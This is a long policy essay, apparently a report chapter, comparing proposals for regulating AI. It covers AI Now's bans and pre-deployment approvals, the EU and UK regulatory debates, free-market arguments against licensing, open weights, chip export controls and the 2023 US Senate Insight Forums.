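Kak and Myers West argue that technology companies, like banks, should have to demonstrate that they are following the rules. Most people came to accept this for banks after repeated financial crises, they say, because the public can't be expected to find every problem from outside. Governments already require the same of food and medicine makers. The two also want to ban some uses of AI, including fully automated hiring and firing and "emotion recognition", software that claims to read people's feelings from signs such as their faces. The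 FTC and other agencies would enforce existing law, while Congress would pass stronger competition laws and limits on what data companies may collect.

The limits on data would also limit AI, since a company cannot build a system from data it is not allowed to hold. Existing law in Europe had already had some of this effect. Italy's privacy regulator had banned ChatGPT under data protection law less than two weeks before the report came out, and a Dutch appeal court had ruled against automated firing.

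Unusually for a group that wanted stricter rules, AI Now distrusted audits. Kak and Myers West observe that nobody had agreed which harms an auditor should look for or how to measure them, which leaves the company or its contractor free to choose the easy ones. An audit also tends to check how well a system works without considering whether anyone should use it. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. Kak and Myers West have more faith in narrow inspections that test for a breach of a particular law, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago.

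AI Now developed the argument into a programme that August with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, and Accountable Tech, a campaign group. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) begins with enforcement of existing civil rights, consumer and competition law by the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies. New legislation would then ban:

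- emotion recognition
- predictive policing
- facial recognition in public places
- "social scoring", or rating people on their general behaviour
- hiring, firing and managing workers entirely by machine.

The three groups also proposed barring the dominant cloud companies, which they named as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from owning large commercial AI products. The ban would probably have forced Microsoft to choose between its cloud business and its stake in OpenAI.

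Before deploying any system that remained legal, a company would have to document the harms it could foresee and its plans for reducing them, and show that the system worked as advertised and complied with the law. Regulators could demand further tests before approving the system, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database. After deployment, the company would have to assess the system's effects on civil rights and privacy every year, and independent auditors would check the assessments. The three groups modeled this process on drug approval, in which only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. However, they did not ask for an "FDA for AI" or say which agency would approve systems.

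The approval process proposed in *Zero Trust* was broader than the frontier-model licences that GovAI's researchers and their co-authors had discussed a month earlier, because it would apply to software for sorting job applications as well as to GPT-4.

AI Now's own complaint about audits also applies here. If nobody agrees on what harm an auditor should measure, a company cannot prove that its product is free of that harm. A drug company states what its drug is for, and a trial compares patients who take it with patients who do not, but a general-purpose model has no such stated use. The three groups answered that tests would differ between systems but every system should meet a common minimum, which they took from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. A coalition of civil rights, technology and human rights organisations had recently called for the government to apply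 the blueprint's five protections: safe and effective systems, no algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. This answer is good enough for a hiring tool, because the law already defines discrimination in employment. But "safe and effective" still needs a definition for a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

### The dispute over general-purpose models in Europe

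The European Commission's draft of the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict duties in areas such as medical care or recruitment. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* explains that this effectively exempted developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) from several requirements, because they had not designed their models for a particular use. A hospital or employer that used such a model for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet those requirements instead.

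On 13 April Kak, Myers West and researchers from Mozilla, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Yale published a brief against the exemption, and 57 organisations and individuals signed it. They asked the EU to hold developers responsible for their data and design choices. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, they also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Under the draft Act, national authorities would have done most of the enforcement.

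BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued against including general-purpose AI, saying this would defeat the Act's purpose of covering well-defined high-risk situations. BSA described the draft's design correctly, but the brief's argument about who can fix a faulty model was stronger. An employer can test a model's answers and stop using the model, but it usually can't inspect the training data, let alone change it. The final Act did give duties to developers of general-purpose models.

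### Who would enforce the rules

In March 2023 the British government proposed to regulate AI without a new law. It published five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, though at first they would have no legal duty to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that much of the economy had no regulator to apply the principles. For example, nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment, and central government departments often had no direct regulator for work such as paying benefits.

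The institute commissioned a law firm, AWO, to test this on three imaginary cases, assuming that a bill loosening data protection law would pass unchanged. A person harmed by a bank's AI mortgage assessment had the most protection. She would find it very hard to discover the problem, but the financial regulator had strong powers and a free ombudsman could settle her complaint. An employee harmed by AI software that managed shifts had some rights but, in AWO's judgement, no practical way to enforce most of them. A benefits claimant who got bad advice from a DWP chatbot had the least protection. The only likely enforcer was the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and AWO thought it very unlikely to prevent the harm.

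In a shorter briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute made 18 recommendations to the government. It suggested a pilot "AI ombudsman" to take up complaints from people in unregulated sectors. Regulators would have a legal duty to act on the five principles and report to Parliament on their progress. They would also get more money and powers to demand information from developers. The institute noted that regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines spend tens of millions of pounds a year or more. It also asked Parliament to clarify liability, since large developers could otherwise use contracts to pass the risk to their smaller customers.

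Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, also wanted to build on existing regulators. His proposal, in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, would have given two powers to agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. An agency could issue subpoenas for the data, code and documents behind an algorithm in its field, whether a vendor or a user held them. It could then set binding rules for a whole category of algorithms, such as those that analyse CVs, if it could show that:

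- the category posed risks to opportunities such as jobs, credit or housing, or to health care or essential services
- it affected more than a set number of people, or more than 25 per cent of a particular group such as an occupation
- the agency already regulated the decisions in question.

The rules might cover accuracy, discrimination, disclosure, and a right to a human alternative. Engler preferred this approach to a single AI regulator, which would have had to separate the human part of each decision from the automated part. He acknowledged that making a federal rule takes years, that the rules would always lag behind new products, and that the powers would not by themselves give agencies the staff to use them. He thought updating every civil rights and consumer law would be better but perhaps politically impossible.

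Senators also discussed these concerns at the AI Insight Forums, holding a session on high-impact uses of AI on 1 November and one on privacy and liability a week later. In a roadmap published the following May, Schumer and his three colleagues supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, asked committees to look for gaps in how existing law applied to AI, and left the drafting of legislation to them.

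### One rejected job application

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job. The employer uses a vendor's software to score her CV and a video interview, and automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off. The software passes 50% of men but only 30% of women, so the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. US guidelines generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the most successful group's as evidence of possible discrimination.

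In 2023 the applicant would have seen only a rejection email. If she had somehow learned the figures, she could have complained to the EEOC about the employer. But the EEOC could not directly enforce the law against the vendor for making and selling the tool, even if hundreds of other employers were using it. The proposals would have helped her in different ways:

| Proposal | What would change for the applicant |
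|---|---|
| Kak and Myers West | The employer could not leave the decision to software, and it and the vendor would have to prove that any tool they used was lawful. |
| Joint EU brief, for an applicant in Europe | If the vendor had built on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would share responsibility. |
| Accountable Tech | A fully automated rejection would be illegal. If a person decided with the software's help, she would get notice of its use, an explanation and a way to complain. |
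| Ada Lovelace Institute, for an applicant in Britain | An ombudsman could help with her complaint or direct her to the right regulator. |
| Brookings | The EEOC could obtain the vendor's code and data, set standards for all such tools and seek compensation. |

An employer could try to get around the bans by paying somebody to glance at each score and click "reject", then arguing that the process was no longer fully automated.

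The example also shows why AI Now did not trust audits alone. If the vendor adjusts the software until 41 of every 100 women pass, the ratio becomes 41 ÷ 50 = 0.82. An auditor who checks only that ratio will approve the tool, even if the video score has nothing to do with warehouse work. The requirement in *Zero Trust* to prove that a product works as advertised could reveal that problem, as could Engler's accuracy standards. His rules would probably come too late for this applicant but would protect later ones.

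### Dangers that arise before deployment

Researchers who gave priority to regulating frontier models had a serious objection to rules of this kind. If thieves steal a dangerous model, or its developer publishes the weights, before any employer or ministry has deployed it, there is no rejected applicant to complain and no agency responsible for how the model is used.

Defenders can reply that several of the proposals also cover developers. The joint EU brief was mainly about the development stage. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted companies to notify the government when they began large training runs, and to report on their training data and internal audits. It wanted these rules to cover all powerful foundation models, because it thought "frontier" was too hard to define. Engler's proposed subpoenas would cover developers. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* lists inaccuracy, discrimination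 and misuse of data among the flaws that audits have uncovered. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to test its product before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that well-documented harms and possible existential ones call for much the same institutions, above all regulators able to examine developers.

This argument is convincing for faults that show up in ordinary use, but less so for a catastrophe. A company can lose only what it has, so liability gives a developer worth $10 billion no more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. Notice of a training run would have warned the British government but not allowed it to stop the run. Approval before deployment would come too late to prevent the theft of a finished model. But a licensing office for frontier models would not have helped the warehouse applicant either, because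 the software that rejected her might need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Where the proposals stood in 2026

Europe has gone furthest with bans. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited social scoring, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and some kinds of predictive policing. It also classes many hiring and benefits systems as high-risk, but the rules for those systems have not yet taken effect.

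Congress has passed neither Engler's proposal nor a comprehensive privacy law. Enforcing existing law, the first principle of *Zero Trust*, has become harder at the federal level. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, the kind most people would bring against a biased algorithm. Private lawsuits remain possible, and in 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday, a vendor of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, it will close part of the gap Engler identified.

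Britain still relies on general law to regulate AI. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that no use of AI is specifically banned there, although data protection, employment and equality law apply. The data protection bill that worried the Ada Lovelace Institute lapsed in 2024, but a 2025 act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions. The government has not set up an AI ombudsman, but it has published guidance on hiring tools, *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), to which the institute contributed. The institute also sat on the committee that advised the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, on a model bill about AI at work. Parliament has not adopted the bill.

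The plan to separate cloud computing from AI has made no visible progress. Amazon, Google and Microsoft still run the largest clouds and either sell leading models or own stakes in the companies that do. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) repeated the 2023 argument that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in these companies.

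## The case for relying on existing law and avoiding new controls

AI Now and its allies wanted agencies to enforce existing law and Congress to add bans and approval requirements. Several free-market organisations also supported enforcing existing law but expected most of the proposed bans and requirements to do more harm than good. The most active were the R Street Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, along with ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, took similar positions.

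Opponents of new controls argued that the law already forbids fraud, discrimination and the sale of unsafe products, whether or not software is involved. They said that rules written in 2023 would turn legislators' guesses about a poorly understood technology into lasting requirements. In their view, large companies could afford to comply but start-ups might not, and users would never see the products that the rules had discouraged. In 2017 the Mercatus Center had called its preferred starting point "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may generally try new technologies and business models without asking first.

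### Castro's ten principles

Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, turned this outlook into a checklist for legislators. Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, advised them to:

- hold AI to the same standard as people, so that software may check visitors' identities wherever a security guard may
- regulate performance instead of process, for example by making lenders show that a credit model judges risk accurately for every protected group, without telling them what data to use
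- regulate sectors instead of the technology, as governments have separate rules for scalpels and kitchen knives
- deal with the whole of a problem, since a ban on police facial recognition would do nothing about wrongful arrests that have other causes
- define AI precisely (an early draft of the EU's AI Act would probably have covered Microsoft Excel)
- enforce the rules that already exist
- count the full costs of a rule, including products that never reach the market
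- find the most efficient way to achieve a rule's purpose
- treat all firms equally, whatever their size or home country
- bring in technical experts.

The advice about performance is probably the most useful to a regulator. It would cover the software that rejected the warehouse applicant, however the vendor had built it. But, like the approvals proposed in *Zero Trust*, it lacks an agreed measure for chatbots. A single standard for people and machines is harder to accept, because a faulty program may reject the same person at hundreds of companies, while a prejudiced manager can reject only the people who apply to that manager.

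Legislators in California and Illinois have since ignored the advice to treat firms equally and imposed some duties only on developers with large revenues. Castro argues that if a rule costs too much for small firms, legislators should make it cheaper for everyone, because consumers need the same protection from a small company as from a large one. Engine Advocacy (2023), which advocates for start-ups, made a less sweeping request in its comments to the NTIA, saying that developing AI was already extremely costly and that regulation should not make it even less affordable.

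### The comparison with earlier panics

In May, Castro and his colleague Patrick Grady tried to explain why so many people wanted new rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or music. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) described a four-stage cycle. At first, few people know about a new tool or fear it. Critics, threatened industries and journalists then spread alarm, which politicians repeat. The fear subsides as the public gets used to the tool, and eventually the critics move on to something newer.

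Grady and Castro cited earlier panics. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. In 1916 Britain's home secretary, Herbert Samuel, largely blamed films for rising juvenile crime. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro judged that alarm about generative AI was still rising, and asked policymakers to delay any law aimed directly at the technology until the panic had passed.

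Grady and Castro's main cases are all about books, recorded music and films. Had they chosen asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide, they would have found early warnings that were right and delays that killed people. Their own cases also involved a good deal of intervention. Hollywood adopted a production code, British censors banned films and, after a Senate hearing, the American musicians' union ended a recording ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro accept that some past concerns were legitimate and that society often adapted to reduce the risks. Their advice on timing is harder to defend, because nobody can tell during an alarm whether it will pass, and a justified alarm might never reach the stage at which they would allow legislation.

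They also corrected Senator Chris Murphy, who had said that ChatGPT decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. They were right that ChatGPT makes no such decision, but Murphy was right that nobody had programmed the chemistry in. Anderljung and colleagues based much of their case for regulation on the fact that these models can gain abilities nobody programmed.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, made a similar comparison at the eighth Insight Forum on 6 December. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Experts disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and policymakers could not tell who was right. She still proposed preparing for it through an institute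 modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to alert if somebody built it.

Physicists had a good answer to the fear about the collider, since cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years. No comparable record exists for machines more capable than people. Omaar's institute would reduce some of the uncertainty, but anyone who thinks the danger begins when somebody builds AGI would consider an alert after that point too late.

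### Licences, global bodies and computing power

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, wrote at length against the licensing proposals. He and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, argued in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that the federal government already had over 430 departments, some with the power to recall unsafe products. A new agency makes sense if it brings together expertise that existing agencies lack. Technical knowledge of AI might qualify, but deciding how much risk to accept in a car or a medical device takes knowledge of transport or medicine, which existing agencies have. An AI agency would become a miniature version of the whole government. It would also be prone to regulatory capture, because the leading companies would help write the first rules and gain from raising their rivals' costs.

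Thierer and Chilson thought Congress was more likely to require audits than licences, and they objected to mandatory audits too. They argued that a financial audit checks whether the accounts add up, but the result of an algorithmic audit depends on how the auditor ranks privacy, accuracy and other values. Developers also update some systems weekly or even daily, so an audit might be out of date by the time it was finished. AI Now had distrusted audits for a similar reason, because there was no agreed standard for them, but it concluded that governments should ban some uses outright.

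Thierer and Chilson's argument about expertise works well for cars and medical devices but is less persuasive for frontier models, because no existing agency was responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model could help somebody make a pathogen. Recall powers would also be little use once thousands of people had copied a model's weights. Thierer and Chilson accepted that existing regulation might have gaps, and advised Congress to look first at strengthening the agencies it already had.

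In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) opposed a global regulator and a pause on training. His main objection was that no major power would hold back its own AI while its adversaries advanced theirs. He considered nuclear arms control a poor precedent because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few other uses, while data and computing power are easy to get and have almost unlimited uses. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his view that finding unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance.

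Thierer accepted that autonomous weapons and police use of facial recognition might need some precaution. For most other risks he recommended constant communication between governments, along with "soft law", by which he meant voluntary standards and informal norms.

The point about rivalry is hard to dismiss, since neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on training. But Thierer overstated how easy it is to get enough computing power. He cited a 2016 article to show that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, whereas a frontier model in 2023 needed thousands of specialised chips. Export controls already limited China's supply of them, and the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed would not have required monitoring home computers.

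### Labels and liability for chatbots

At the forum on elections on 8 November, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute opposed a mandatory warning label on all election material made with generative AI (*Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, 2023). She argued that, under a broad definition, a campaign that put a filter on a photograph would need the same label as one that faked an opponent's voice, and voters would soon stop noticing the label. She added that the First Amendment protects political speech, including advertising. She preferred to leave disclosure to platforms such as Google, which had decided to require it in political advertisements, and to use existing law against people who do harm. Her objection to the label is a good one, but a law limited to realistic fakes of candidates would avoid much of it.

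Lawyers disagreed more sharply about Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. The protection does not cover content the service helped to create or develop. Suppose a blog falsely reports that a man was convicted of theft. Section 230 protects a search engine that shows a line from the blog. It is much less clear that the law protects a chatbot that summarises the blog in its own words, and even less clear if the chatbot invents the conviction.

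In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* on privacy and liability, Castro argued that services using AI should not face liability where nearly identical services do not. His argument would favour protecting at least the summary. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 1993, to remove Section 230 protection against claims involving generative AI. The R Street Institute (2023) and other organisations opposed it in a joint letter that December. They noted that the courts had not yet ruled on the question and worried most about state laws. A bill in Texas would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs, and without Section 230 a state could use such a law to censor AI services. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass S. 1993 that month.

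Castro's position on liability fits poorly with the claim that existing law is enough. The man in the example has a remedy for a false statement only if he can sue somebody for it. Courts can also rule for AI companies without relying on Section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia court used ordinary defamation law to reject a radio host's claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT output that falsely linked him to embezzlement.

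### The defence of open weights

Thierer and Chilson warned that a new agency would probably constrain open-source AI. Licensing works best when a developer controls access to its model, and publishing the weights gives up that control. Supporters of open release saw that loss of control as an advantage. Outsiders can inspect an open model, and a small firm or university can adapt it without sending its data to a large company. The developer also cannot later raise the price or withdraw the model. An opinion article in The Hill made a similar case for spreading AI widely, on the grounds that a handful of researchers cannot find every flaw.

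These arguments had supporters outside the free-market think tanks. Mozilla's researchers had joined AI Now in asking the EU to regulate general-purpose models, and in October 2023 Mozilla organised a public statement that defended openness as a way to make AI safer and more competitive. One signatory was Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which released the weights of its models. The signatories accepted that people could misuse open models but pointed out that the same was true of closed ones.

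Defenders of open release usually ask how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed model. The models of 2023 probably added very little, and Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about later ones. The NTIA reached a similar view in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. That policy depends on officials noticing a dangerous ability before a developer publishes the weights.

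### One harm the law covers and one it does not

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 the FTC barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency did not need an AI statute, because Congress had prohibited unfair business practices in 1938. This supports Castro's claim about existing law, although the order came three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system.

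If a company copies a woman's photographs and posts from public websites to train a model, no general federal law entitles her to find out, to object or to have her data deleted. Some states give people such rights, but many of their privacy laws exempt publicly available information. Speaking for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Jain (2023) told senators in *Statement of Samir Jain* that privacy legislation was the most important step they could take to protect privacy from AI. Chris Lewis, who led the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also wanted Congress to start with privacy legislation. Castro told the same forum that many fears about AI and privacy would fade. In its comments to the NTIA, the R Street Institute acknowledged that Congress had not finished a privacy law, but treated this as a reason for the agency not to lay the foundation for new rules.

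Existing federal law therefore does not protect the woman enough, but she may not need a law about AI. A general privacy law would cover every company that collects her data, however it used the data, in line with Castro's advice to deal with the whole problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group outside this camp, similarly argues that policymakers sometimes only need to make better use of existing laws, but that privacy calls for a new law covering all corporate surveillance.

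### Harm that a court cannot repair

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, thought the courts would handle some AI cases well. But Arnold (2023) warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that liability law might also penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. One difficulty is tracing responsibility. If one company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and an anonymous user commits fraud with it, the victim may find nobody to sue.

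Those who feared catastrophe had the more basic objection that compensation is useless if the harm is irreversible. At the same session as Omaar, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, told senators that they could not reuse the approach of the last 50 years. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the senators that nobody had to build such systems before protections against them existed.

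Thierer replies that precaution also has drawbacks, including the loss of useful products and of lessons from trial and error. He cites historians who blame regulation for cutting off such learning in nuclear power and advanced aviation. An article in the National Law Review cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo to support a moratorium on AI rules. They found that greater liability risk for suppliers of polymers, the plastics in many implants, led to much less innovation in medical implants. However, the threat of lawsuits discouraged innovation in that case, and free-market writers generally prefer lawsuits to permits.

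Thierer's argument for trial and error is reasonable for hiring software, because the first serious accident would probably be small enough to learn from. A model that could help somebody to start a pandemic might cause a first accident too large for that approach, and voluntary norms would do little to stop a developer that ignored them.

### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration adopted much of this position. It revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* reports. The administration's action plan that July encouraged developers to release open models. R Street had submitted comments on the plan, but the similarity alone does not show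 that think tanks caused the change. Trump's party had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, and AI companies and investors were also lobbying for lighter rules.

Thierer and his colleagues also opposed AI bills in the states. Thierer's running list of his work includes testimony against a bill in Connecticut and a letter to Virginia's governor against another, which the governor vetoed in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Illinois still passed its frontier AI law the following July. *The high price of regulating AI*, an article excerpted on R Street's website, describes the state laws as a rejection of Thierer's approach in favour of broad compliance duties.

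Existing law did not always seem sufficient, even in Washington. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

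## The case for building public capacity at home and abroad

Officials need to know what frontier models can do, whether their government licenses the models, applies discrimination law to them or leaves them alone. In 2023 several think tanks, including the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in Washington and the Tony Blair Institute in London, argued that officials did not know this, and that a government that cannot build, test or buy advanced AI can neither govern it nor compete with rival countries. Researchers at CNAS, CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large foreign-policy think tank, made some of the same arguments.

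In *A New National Purpose* (2023), the former British party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague wrote that a state cannot regulate what it can neither understand nor predict. They also wrote that competition discourages private laboratories from putting safety first, and that these companies might one day become more powerful than the state. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and CNAS fellow who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was more concerned with rivals. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), he told senators that a country that adopted AI quickly might gain a decisive military and economic advantage.

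These two aims call for different spending, because drones bought for an army do not help a laboratory test models for safety.

### Money, computers and people

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. Schmidt later founded and funded SCSP with Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. At the second Insight Forum, *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* asked Congress for $32 billion for non-military AI research, a figure the commission had recommended. Blair and Hague put US spending on such research at $1.73 billion in 2022, so the request was about 18 times as much.

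Part of the money would pay for a National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power and data for researchers and students who could not afford their own. Bajraktari hoped it would also keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024, but technology companies donated much of the computing power, so researchers partly depend on the firms the resource was meant to counterbalance.

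Bajraktari also wanted more H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreign specialists. Congress limits these visas to 85,000 a year for most employers, and in September 2025 President Trump moved policy further from Bajraktari's proposal by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new applications. Bajraktari's other requests included a White House council on technology, chaired by the vice president, and an office to compare American technology with that of other countries.

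On regulation, he was closer to the free-market groups than to the supporters of licensing. He wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors and concentrate on the uses with the largest consequences, good or bad. A central authority might fill the gaps later.

### Controls on chips

While SCSP wanted to speed up American AI, export controls were meant to slow down China's. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) describes how Washington increasingly relied on them for foreign policy. Gregory Allen, who ran CSIS's AI centre, was one of the most influential analysts of the chip rules, according to The Wire China. In April he testified about export controls to a congressional commission on China (Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*), speaking for himself because CSIS takes no institutional positions.

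The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, slowed the data exchange on its chips and kept selling them to China. CSIS (2025) quotes the Commerce Department's judgement that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The department closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and covering many more chips.

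By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of one such chip, the H800, as Allen told a House panel in April 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) also reports his complaint that the bureau enforcing the controls had less money, adjusted for inflation, than when Russia invaded Ukraine, even though its work had become much harder.

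The delay is good evidence for the argument about capacity, since the government took a year to respond to a fairly simple change in a product. It is much weaker evidence that controls work when officials do respond. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, Chinese workarounds and the cost to American firms as continuing problems. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official whose testimony CSET published, argued in 2021 that controls could not be effective without a clear statement of their objectives. The objective has become less clear since. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers.

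### The ninth forum

Many of these people met at the ninth Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023, to discuss national security. Schmidt, Allen, Shanahan, CNAS's co-founder Michèle Flournoy and Anna Puglisi of CSET attended, as did executives from Microsoft, Palantir, Scale AI and several defence suppliers. Chuck Schumer opened by discussing innovation and competition with the Chinese government. Miller counted eight references to China in Schumer's opening remarks of about 450 words.

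In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt drew on visits to Ukraine, where he had seen technology, including AI, make a difference on the battlefield. He argued that a $5,000 drone could easily destroy a $5 million tank, and warned that the United States could lose its military advantage within ten years unless its forces adopted AI faster. Shanahan said they had been slow because the Pentagon paid for many small AI pilot projects but often added the results to old weapons as an afterthought. He recommended designing AI into major weapons programmes from the start, spending much more on it, and normally buying what companies already sold instead of recreating it. Brandon Tseng, the president of the drone maker Shield AI, asked for stable funding, contracting reform and "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security uses (Tseng (2023), in *Brandon Tseng's statement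 for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*). The guests also discussed quicker security clearances and a college to train digital specialists for government.

Only three of the 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions, and Miller judged the session perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the government was building a two-tier system. President Biden's executive order and later draft guidance required safeguards for most agencies but exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) said the exemptions could cover the Department of Homeland Security's use of secret rules to assess whether travellers were a threat, which could lead to long detentions at the border or unexplained visa refusals. The people affected received no notice, and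 the public had no data on how often the system was wrong. The Brennan Center's written statement set out the same exemptions at length.

Toomey wanted national security agencies to follow the same basic rules as other agencies, with narrow exceptions that they would have to justify publicly. Shanahan told the senators that the military could move quickly and still test its systems properly. Testing alone, however, would not guarantee a traveller an explanation or an appeal. Toomey also pointed out that Schmidt's own commission had recommended assessing the risks of AI to privacy, free expression and equal protection, and that the government had ignored the advice. In his statement, Schmidt repeated the commission's $32 billion figure but not that recommendation. Biden issued separate rules for national security systems in October 2024, so these systems were still not governed by the same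 rules as other agencies' systems.

Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, was the only union leader present. As IFPTE reported, he asked Congress to protect government employees who do inherently governmental work from being replaced by a contractor's AI. When executives urged the government to make "big bets", he replied that billions of taxpayers' dollars were at stake. His union has an obvious interest in keeping its members' jobs, but he had found a real weakness in the forum's case for building capacity. A department that buys all its AI may not learn how it works, and if its own engineers leave, it will be less able to judge the next product. Shanahan's proposal to exchange staff between government and technology companies would help, though it would also bring suppliers closer to the government that buys from them.

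### Britain's proposed national laboratory

Blair and Hague published their report through the Tony Blair Institute, whose biggest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. They thought Britain's existing institutions had failed on AI. Even the latest strategies of the government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had hardly mentioned large language models. They wanted to end the Turing Institute's role in AI and replace it with a national laboratory, which they called Sentinel.

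Sentinel would develop ways to examine and control the most capable models, keep the government's knowledge close to the frontier, and study new designs that might be easier to understand. It would not try to push the frontier further unless safety improved too. Blair and Hague expected regulation and research to depend on each other, because nobody yet knew which tests a regulator should require. So they wanted Sentinel to advise a new British regulator and, within about five years, become the basis of an international one. Britain would start alone and invite other countries to join.

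Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley summit. The institute developed from a task force the government had set up two months before Blair and Hague's report.

| | Sentinel, as proposed in June | AI Safety Institute, as created in November |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing and controlling advanced models, and inventing safer ones | Testing advanced models, safety research and sharing the findings |
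| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Role in regulation | The "brain" of a British and then an international regulator | Not a regulator |
| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge (the report cites DeepMind's £1 billion a year for comparison) | An initial £100 million for the task force |
| Other countries | Could join as members | Would work with it as partners |

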